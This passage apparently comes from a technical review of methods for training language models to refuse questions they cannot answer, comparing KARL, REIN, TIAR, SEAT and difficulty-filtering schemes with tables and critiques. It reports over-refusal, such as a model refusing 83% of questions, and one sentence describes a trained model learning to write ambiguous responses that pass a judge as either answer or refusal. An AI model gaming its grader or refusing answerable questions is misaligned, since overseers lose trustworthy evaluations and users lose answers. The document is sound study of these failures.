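Gao and colleagues compare methods by a reliability score, in which T, U and F are the shares of correct answers, refusals and wrong answers:

reliability = (1 − U) · (1 − F) + U · T

The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in per cent. The last column is THS, calculated from their figures.

| Method | Correct | Refused | Wrong | Reliability | THS |
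|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model, told to refuse if unsure | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 | 44.3 | 0 |
| R-Tuning | 24.8 | 56.8 | 18.4 | 49.3 | 11.9 |
| Fixed three-way reward | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 | 59.8 | 26.9 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 | 66.8 | 31.0 |

KARL is the only trained method here that gives more correct answers than the initial model, and it cuts wrong answers by more than two thirds. The fixed reward leaves even fewer, so a developer who mainly wants to avoid errors might still prefer it.

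The reliability score somewhat over-rewards refusals. If s is the share of attempted answers that are right, the formula simplifies to (1 − U) · (s + U). The initial model could raise its score from 44.3 to almost 50 by refusing about 29% of the questions at random, even though random refusals show no knowledge of its own limits. THS, which random refusals can't raise, ranks the four methods in the same order.

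Gao and colleagues write that KARL reduces wrong answers without sacrificing accuracy, which is true relative to the initial model. But rewarding only correct answers brought the same model to 56.3% correct, 13.6 points higher than KARL. Part of this gap comes from KARL's second stage. A model trained with the first-stage rewards throughout gave 50.6% correct answers and refused 18.0%. Compared with that model, KARL's refusal rate is 22.6 points higher, with 14.7 points fewer wrong answers and 7.9 points fewer correct ones.

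After training with KARL, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 26.3% of the questions correctly, refused 49.5% and answered 24.2% incorrectly, for a reliability score of 51.3. With the fixed reward, it scored only 26.0 because it refused 83% of the questions. A baseline called RLKF, which trains the model to prefer some responses over others based on a test done before training, scored 49.4, so good results on this dataset don't seem to require continuous retesting. But RLKF did far worse than KARL on TriviaQA, scoring 43.4 against 73.1.

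### How much comes from fresher labels

KARL differs from the fixed reward in two ways. It estimates at each step whether the model knows the answer, and it trains in stages. Gao and colleagues also report results for parts of the method, which makes it possible to add one change at a time. These are reliability scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Training | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | BioASQ | ARC-Challenge |
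|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed three-way reward | 59.8 | 83.3 | 63.5 | 86.7 |
| KARL's reward alone | 61.0 | 83.6 | 76.5 | 85.4 |
| First-stage mixture throughout | 65.4 | 84.4 | 77.5 | 82.2 |
| Both stages | 66.8 | 85.9 | 79.7 | 88.3 |

On Natural Questions, the full method scores 7.0 points higher than the fixed reward. The step-by-step estimate accounts for only 1.2 of those points, mixing in the simple reward adds 4.4, and switching to a second stage adds 1.4. By THS, the estimate alone does slightly worse than the fixed reward (26.2 against 26.9). The small differences between the estimate and the fixed reward are consistent with how the two are calculated, since they give different rewards only for groups with all three kinds of response.

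By contrast, the estimate alone accounts for 13.0 of the 16.2 points on BioASQ, the biomedical test. It raised correct answers from 39.0% to 52.7% and lowered refusals from 57.0% to 39.0%. BioASQ wasn't part of the training, so the estimate may have limited how far refusing spread to unfamiliar questions. On ARC-Challenge, which wasn't part of the training either, the estimate also lowered refusals, from 18.1% to 6.4%, and raised correct answers from 71.9% to 79.4%. But wrong answers rose too, from 10.0% to 14.2%, so the reliability score fell slightly.

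Some of these differences may be noise. Gao and colleagues varied the share of first-stage questions that used the simple reward, and the refusal rate on Natural Questions was 50.0% with none, 35.5% with a quarter, 40.6% with half, 47.0% with three quarters and 0% with all. The simple reward never favours refusing, so raising its share from a quarter to three quarters should not have increased refusals. If chance alone can move the result this much, a gain of 1.2 points is weak evidence of a real effect.

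The fixed reward uses no labels that could go stale, so even a reliable gain over it wouldn't measure the harm from stale labels. R-Tuning does use fixed labels, but it also trains the model differently, by having it copy target responses. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning on reference answers, without any refusals, lowered Llama's correct answers on Natural Questions from 43.9% to 30.8%, while R-Tuning lowered them to 25.9%. Most of R-Tuning's loss could therefore have come from copying answers rather than from its "I don't know" labels.

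Those labels were also probably correct at the start. Wei and colleagues counted a question as unknown only if the initial model failed it in all 256 attempts, so the model's true rate of right answers to that question is below about 1.2%, with 95% confidence. Few of these questions should become answerable during training, as with the Unknown questions in the PaLM 2-S experiment.

A fair test would run KARL twice with the same questions, stages and group size, changing only the age of the labels. One run would label each question as known or unknown using eight responses from the current model, and the other would use eight responses from the initial model. Wei and colleagues describe a variant of TruthRL that resembles the second run. During reinforcement learning, it uses the results of the 256 attempts to identify unknown questions, and gives a reward of +1 for refusing one and −1 for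 any other response. Comparing this variant directly with KARL would mix the effect of label age with the effect of the number of attempts, since 256 attempts are a much stricter test than eight.

The difference between the two runs might be small in KARL's own setting. KARL trains on each of the 19,200 questions only once, so a question's status can change before its turn only through training on the other questions. A longer run with several epochs would give fixed labels more time to go out of date.

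### REIN and TIAR

Huang and colleagues (August 2026) apply nearly the same rule in REIN, with 16 responses per question instead of eight. They describe the boundary as relative to the current policy, which is the reinforcement learning term for the model at that step. REIN's model reasons towards a draft answer, writes a short judgement of whether the draft is reliable, and then answers or refuses. The reward has separate parts for a correct answer, an accurate judgement, the right format and an appropriate refusal.

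Huang and colleagues tested these parts separately on Qwen2.5-7B with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without the refusal reward, the model answered 84.6% of the problems correctly and 15.2% wrongly. Adding the reward reduced wrong answers to 9.2%, while correct answers fell only slightly, to 84.3%. This is a better trade-off than KARL's, but the task is easier, because the initial model already solved most of the problems.

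REIN also has two phases, but for a different reason than KARL. In the first phase, the prompt includes a hint that the model may answer "I don't know", to make sure the model produces some refusals that training can reward. The second phase removes the hint but keeps the reward for refusing.

On GSM8K, 82.6% of the trained model's refusals were on problems for which none of 64 sampled responses was correct. If those responses came from the trained model, its refusals would count as failures and inflate this figure. REIN's evidence also has limited bearing on stale labels because all of its reinforcement learning used mathematics problems, where a wrong answer often comes from a reasoning slip rather than a missing fact. The numbers also warrant some caution because the paper reports the same twelve baseline results for Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B.

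Pan and colleagues (May 2026) start from the fixed reward and adjust it. They test questions in advance only to build baselines for comparison. TIAR itself uses the current group of eight to estimate how often the model is right when it attempts the question:

p̂ = correct answers / (correct answers + wrong answers)

After GRPO calculates the advantages from the fixed reward, TIAR adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of every refusal. In the Aldburn group with one correct answer, four wrong ones and three refusals, p̂ is 0.2, so each refusal gains 0.6 and its advantage rises from 0.54 to 1.14. KARL gives the same refusals an advantage of −0.38, because it treats a success rate of one in five as proof that the model knows the answer, while TIAR treats it as a reason to refuse.

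Pan and colleagues first tried adding 1 − 2p̂ to the reward itself. This also changed the group's average, which weakened the advantage of rare correct answers on hard questions. Accuracy was 0.76 points lower than with the fixed reward, so they adjust the advantages afterwards instead.

The quantity 1 − 2p̂ is positive exactly when wrong answers outnumber correct ones, and refusals already have a positive advantage in that case. The adjustment therefore strengthens the existing push without moving the threshold of 0.5, although the paper presents it as a way to replace that fixed threshold with one that adapts to the question.

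This may explain why the gains are small. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, TIAR had a better abstention score than the fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets, about what we would expect by chance, and each result comes from a single training run. Most of these datasets also test something else, such as whether a model declines questions with a false premise or no objective answer. Labels for such questions don't go out of date, because the questions stay unanswerable whatever the model learns.

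### Limits of testing at every step

KARL's rule is lenient because it counts a question as known if just one of eight responses is correct. If the model attempts the question every time, it is more likely than not to pass this test once its true accuracy on the question is above about 8%, whereas the fixed reward favours an attempt only above 50%. KARL can therefore push a model to answer a question that it gets wrong nine times out of ten, which would be a poor policy for medical advice. The rule would also work badly for training on multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses at random among four options has a 90% chance of being right at least once in eight attempts.

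Refusals distort the estimate in the opposite direction. Suppose the model is right 20% of the time when it attempts a question. If it always attempts, a group of eight responses contains a correct answer 83% of the time. With the same knowledge, this falls to 57% if the model refuses half the time, and to 15% if it refuses nine times out of ten. As refusals become more common, fewer groups contain right answers, wrong answers and refusals together, so KARL's reward becomes more like the fixed one. The simple reward in the first stage probably helps by keeping the number of attempts high. TIAR's estimate avoids this bias by leaving refusals out, but it rests on very few attempts when most responses are refusals.

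Group size also matters, but its effect on refusals differed between KARL and REIN. With four responses per question instead of eight, KARL's reliability score on Natural Questions fell from 66.8 to 56.3, and refusals rose from 40.6% to 56.8%. Gao and colleagues explain that a small group often contains no correct answer, so KARL wrongly counts the question as unknown. Sixteen responses gave about the same result as eight. In REIN, the estimate was right for 78.4% of GSM8K problems with four responses, 84.2% with eight and 89.7% with 16, but smaller groups led to slightly fewer refusals.

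The training set also has to include enough questions that the model can't answer. When Gao and colleagues trained only on questions that the initial model got right about 90% of the time, the final model refused 0.5% of Natural Questions and answered 51.0% wrongly. Nearly every group of sampled answers contained a correct one, so the model was almost never rewarded for refusing. Training only on questions that the initial model got right about 10% of the time worked as well as the standard mix.

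Sampling takes a lot of compute, but perhaps less than it seems. KARL generates 153,600 responses for its 19,200 questions. A one-off test with ten answers per question would need 192,000, and the test with 256 attempts would need 4.9 million. KARL uses the same responses to estimate what the model knows and to train it, so a developer who already uses GRPO gets the estimate with almost no extra compute. A developer who planned ordinary fine-tuning also has to consider that fixed labels can be reused in later runs from the same initial model, while KARL needs new responses for each run.

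Every response that isn't a refusal also has to be graded during training, and Gao and colleagues use a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge. They found that if the judge also decides what counts as a refusal, the trained model learns to write responses that can pass as either an answer or a refusal. To prevent this, they detect refusals by matching fixed phrases and send only the other responses to the judge.

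## Other training data scored on the initial model

Developers also use scores from the initial model to remove unfamiliar facts from training data, choose problems of suitable difficulty for reinforcement learning, and set targets for how confident a model should sound. All of these scores can go out of date as the model changes. Researchers have compared old scores with updated ones for fact removal and problem difficulty, but the argument that confidence targets go out of date rests mainly on analogy. A related problem arises when developers fine-tune a model on something else after it has learned to refuse.

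### Filters that remove unknown facts

A knowledge filter deletes training questions whose answers the initial model doesn't know, because learning unknown facts tends to displace known ones. Gekhman and colleagues tested such a filter on PaLM 2-S by deleting the Unknown questions from each training set and training on the rest. At the best epoch, the deletion made almost no difference to test accuracy, so a developer who stops training early gains little accuracy from the filter. By epoch 50, the filtered sets gave higher accuracy, and the advantage was larger where Unknown questions had made up more of the original set.

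An outdated filter should do less harm than an outdated refusal label. If fine-tuning enables the model to answer the Aldburn library question, the filter has left out a useful example, but a refusal label would train the model to refuse a question it can answer.

Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, updated the filter partway through training, and their method does retest the model:

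1. Sort about 169,000 questions into the SliCK categories.
2. Fine-tune the model with LoRA on the MaybeKnown questions only, until test accuracy peaks.
3. Put all the questions to the tuned model and sort them again.
4. Fine-tune it further, at half the initial learning rate, on the questions that are now MaybeKnown, plus a fifth of those that are now HighlyKnown.

(They name WikiQA as their dataset, but the questions seem to follow the templates of EntityQuestions.)

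They also tested the initial model twice with no training in between, the control missing from Zhu and colleagues' rehearsal counts. This table gives the results for Qwen2-7B, calculated from the paper's totals. "Right" refers to greedy answers across ten prompts.

| First test | Second test | After fine-tuning | Without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never right | Sometimes right | 7.0% | 5.1% |
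| Never right | Always right | 3.7% | 0% |
| Always right | Sometimes right | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Always right | Never right | 9.3% | 0% |

Chance could explain most of the small changes, but not the large ones. None of these questions were in the first round of training, so 3.7% of the excluded questions became reliably answerable through training on other questions. LLaMA3-8B had fewer large changes, with 2.6% of questions going from never to always answered correctly and 1.1% going the other way.

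Li and colleagues suggest that the model inferred some answers from related facts. They found that 77% of the names in questions that rose from WeaklyKnown to MaybeKnown were linked to names in the training questions. But they don't give this figure for questions that didn't improve, and common answers such as countries would link many questions anyway.

The second round of training raised Qwen2-7B's test accuracy from 32.98% to 33.80%, and LLaMA3-8B's from 39.16% to 39.59%. Training Qwen2-7B for longer on the original selection brought its accuracy to only 33.0% at its peak, even in a run of 25 epochs. However, the second round also used a lower learning rate and repeated some well-known questions, so the updated selection may not explain the whole gain. Li and colleagues also ran a narrower comparison that left out those repeats. Qwen2-7B's accuracy was 33.24% without the questions that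 had risen from WeaklyKnown and 33.62% with them, so the outdated filter seems to have lowered its accuracy by about 0.4 points. More rounds of retesting brought no further gain.

The paper's abstract also claims that the method increases the knowledge acquired by 24%. This figure is the number of questions that became HighlyKnown in the second round (3,732) divided by the number that did in the first (15,533). These questions are in the training set, so some of the gain is memorisation.

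### Why medium difficulty teaches the most

In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, much of the computation goes into generating solutions. To avoid wasting computation, developers often test the initial model and discard problems that are too easy or too hard. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that many developers keep only problems that the initial model solves 20–80% of the time.

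Filtering problems by how often the initial model solves them can help a lot. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model's rewards barely improved when it was trained on a full set of mathematics problems. The rewards rose significantly when the set was limited to problems that the initial model had solved between one and four times in eight attempts.

GRPO can only use groups that contain both right and wrong answers. If the model solves a problem with probability p, and rewards are 1 or 0, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p). This variance is zero when p is 0 or 1, so the model learns nothing from problems it always or never solves.

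Now suppose that the success rate on one problem rises from 0.05 to 0.5 and then to 0.95 during training. With groups of eight answers, the calculation gives:

| Success rate | Variance p(1 − p) | Chance of both right and wrong answers in a group | Average size of an advantage, ignoring its sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0475 | 34% | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 99% | 0.93 |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 34% | 0.23 |

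A 20–80% filter based on the initial model would usually exclude this problem for the whole run, even when the model could learn the most from it. A problem that started with a success rate of 0.5 would stay in the data after reaching 0.95, when the model learns nothing from two thirds of its groups. Neither mistake gives the model a wrong target, so they mainly waste computation and slow learning.

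Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, offer a more formal argument. They consider training with a penalty of weight β for moving away from the initial model, and calculate how far the initial model is from the best model under that objective. For a given problem, the distance is:

distance = log(1 − p + p · e^(1/β)) − p/β

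They claim that this distance is always at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), which is largest at p = 0.5. The claim is wrong as stated. With p = 0.5 and β = 1, the distance is 0.120, which is below the claimed minimum of 0.125. With β = 0.1, the distance is larger at p = 0.05 (6.5) than at p = 0.5 (4.3). The theorem therefore doesn't show that medium difficulty is best, but the simpler argument about mixed groups still holds.

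### Fixed and updated difficulty scores compared

Bae and colleagues also ran the most direct test of outdated difficulty scores. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems, with 16 answers to each of 16 problems per step, and compared an updated filter with fixed ones. The updated filter calculated each problem's success rate from the current model's 16 answers, discarded problems outside the 20–80% range, and kept sampling until the batch was full. The fixed filters used the same range but scored every problem before training.

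| Selection | Average score on five mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| No filter | 26.3 |
| Fixed, scored on the initial model | 26.3 |
| Fixed, scored on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.4 |
| Updated at every step | 29.8 |

Selecting problems by the initial model's scores gave no improvement over using every problem, while updated scores added 3.5 points. Scores from a larger model also worked better than the initial model's. The selected problems were easier for the larger model than for the initial model but harder for it than for the final model, so its scores may have better matched the model midway through training.

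Some of these differences could be noise. When Bae and colleagues discarded only the problems for which the model gave no right answers, the average fell to 24.9. The model learns almost nothing from those problems about which answers are right, although small rewards for format and language could still have some effect. A difference of one or two points may therefore mean little. The 3.5-point gain is more convincing because most of it comes from MATH500 and OlympiadBench, two of the larger tests. But the updated filter also generates more answers and fills every batch with mixed groups, so fresher scores may not explain the whole gain.

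A month earlier, *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had introduced a simpler form of updated selection called dynamic sampling. It discards a problem if the current model's answers are all right or all wrong, then samples more problems to fill the batch. Adding it as the last of several changes to the training of Qwen2.5-32B raised the score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42 to 50. The comparison run had no filter, so the 8-point gain doesn't measure how much worse a fixed filter with outdated scores would do. The share of problems with only right answers kept rising during training, which shows why scores go out of date.

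Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *DARE*, measured how quickly difficulty estimates become inaccurate. While training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, they compared several estimates with the failure rate in fresh answers from the current model. The failure rates in two independent sets of fresh answers differed by about 0.17 on average, so no estimate could be expected to do much better. The existing methods were all off by more than 0.25, and their errors began to grow after about 40 training steps. One of these methods reused the failure rate from the last time the model attempted the problem.

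Their remedy is to reuse old answers but weight them by how likely the current model is to produce them:

estimated failure rate = Σ wₖ(1 − rₖ) / Σ wₖ

Here rₖ is 1 if the k-th stored answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The weight wₖ is that answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it, with limits on extreme values. If the current model is a third as likely to give a stored wrong answer, that answer counts a third as much.

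More accurate estimates made training faster but had little effect on final accuracy. Models trained on randomly chosen problems reached 67.4% on MATH-500, compared with 67.9% for the method that reused the last failure rate and 69.8% for the weighted estimate. A method that asked the model to judge difficulty also reached 69.8%, even though it systematically rated easy problems as too hard. The standard error of each score is about 2 points, so this experiment gives little reason to think that outdated scores limit what the model can eventually learn. Bae and colleagues' larger gain may depend on the model, the data or the length of training.

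### The cost of keeping difficulty scores current

Dynamic sampling can require up to seven times as many generated answers as standard GRPO, according to Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Kalman Meets Curriculum*. (This Zhu is not the lead author of CRaFT.) Storing old results takes less compute, but *Beyond Normalization* (2026) points out that on a large dataset the model may improve so much within one epoch that a stored score is out of date by the time the problem comes up again.

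*Kalman Meets Curriculum* proposes a compromise called KGPS. It stores an estimated success rate for every problem and the uncertainty of that estimate. After each training step, the uncertainty increases in proportion to how far the model's parameters moved. New answers to a problem update its estimate and reduce the uncertainty. The method then selects problems with the highest expected value of p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so it can return to a problem that once looked too hard after the model has changed enough. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, KGPS generated 83% fewer answers than dynamic sampling and scored 0.12 points higher on average across six mathematics tests.

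Updated selection can also have drawbacks. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that, after accuracy peaked around step 75, a model trained with dynamic sampling improved less than one trained without it. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that sampling the same number of answers for every problem discards too many hard ones. In the worked example, when the success rate is 0.05, a group of eight answers contains no right answer about two thirds of the time. A group of 32 would contain both right and wrong answers 81% of the time.

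### Confidence targets

Some developers train a model to predict how likely it is to answer correctly. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Kadavath and colleagues had earlier trained a separate model to predict whether a language model knows the answer to a question. The target was the share of the language model's sampled answers that were right. A developer could also train a model to state that share as its confidence. R-Tuning's main method is a cruder version with only two levels, "I am sure" and "I am unsure".

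Suppose the initial model answers the Aldburn question correctly four times out of ten, so its target is "40% confident". If fine-tuning raises its success rate to 80%, training on the old target makes it much too underconfident. If the model instead forgets the answer, training on that target makes it overconfident, which is probably worse for a user.

R-Tuning can make its own targets out of date, because its examples for uncertain questions pair the correct answer with "I am unsure". As the model learns the answer, "I am unsure" becomes less accurate. Examples whose only target is "I don't know" avoid this problem because they don't teach the answer.

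Developers can avoid fixed targets by scoring the stated confidence against the answer the model has just given. One suitable penalty is the Brier score, (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model is currently right with probability p, the expected penalty is:

expected penalty = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The expected penalty is lowest when c equals p, so the best confidence to state changes with the model's accuracy. In the Aldburn example, if the true rate is 80%, the expected penalty is 0.32 for stating 40% and 0.16 for stating 80%.

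REIN already rewards a simple form of stated confidence in this way, through the model's judgement of each draft answer, but the published tests don't compare this with a target based on the initial model.

Fu and colleagues provide the closest direct evidence of harm, since their fixed judge made more false "yes" predictions after each update and the retrained one did not. But the judge is separate from the model that answers, so the result applies only by analogy to confidence the model itself states.

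### Refusals lost in later fine-tuning

A model that has learned to admit when it doesn't know an answer may lose that ability when developers fine-tune it on new facts. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *SEAT*. They trained Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to memorise one of three datasets: two of invented facts (PISTOL and TOFU) and one of news from after the models' training data ended. They then asked questions that no model could be expected to answer. Before this training, both models typically admitted that they didn't know.

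SEAT changes ordinary fine-tuning in two ways. It freezes most of the parameters, chosen at random, and trains only the rest. In tests on Llama3-8B-Instruct, freezing 80% worked best. It also makes a copy of each training example with the main person or thing replaced by an invented one, and penalises the model for responding differently from the initial model:

L = L_task + γ · KL(initial model ‖ tuned model, on the altered examples)

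This has the same form as the self-distillation loss, with γ as the weight of the penalty. If the model is learning who designed the library in Aldburn, the altered question might ask about a library in a town that doesn't exist. The initial model would probably answer "I don't know", and the penalty encourages the tuned model to keep giving that answer.

This table shows how often human judges found that Llama3-8B-Instruct properly acknowledged its lack of knowledge after training:

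| Training method | PISTOL | TOFU | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, all parameters | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LoRA | 0% | 12.7% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 0.5% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Replay, with other unfamiliar data mixed in | 80.6% | 48.7% | 65.4% |
| SEAT | 95.4% | 97.7% | 97.7% |

SEAT also scored at least 99.4% with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and both models still learned the new facts almost perfectly. Both parts of the method contributed. On PISTOL, Llama3-8B-Instruct scored 80.6% with frozen parameters alone and 63.0% with the penalty alone. With the penalty in place, choosing the frozen parameters in other ways made little difference.

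A model that refused everything would also score high on these questions, so Shen and colleagues tested the models on ordinary facts. Average recall was 99.1%, which suggests that SEAT didn't make the models over-refuse in general.

This is direct evidence that later fine-tuning can make models stop refusing, but not that outdated scores cause harm. The test questions stayed unanswerable throughout, so refusing was always correct, and the models failed because they stopped refusing. Pletenev and colleagues similarly found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct almost stopped refusing after training on new facts.

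SEAT could even preserve outdated refusals, because its penalty uses the initial model's responses as the standard. Preserving refusals is safe for questions about invented people and places, but the model might also keep refusing real questions that training has made answerable. The recall test wouldn't detect this, since it used common facts that the initial model already knew. A better test would ask questions whose answers follow from the newly learned facts, and compare how many are answered correctly after SEAT and after ordinary fine-tuning.
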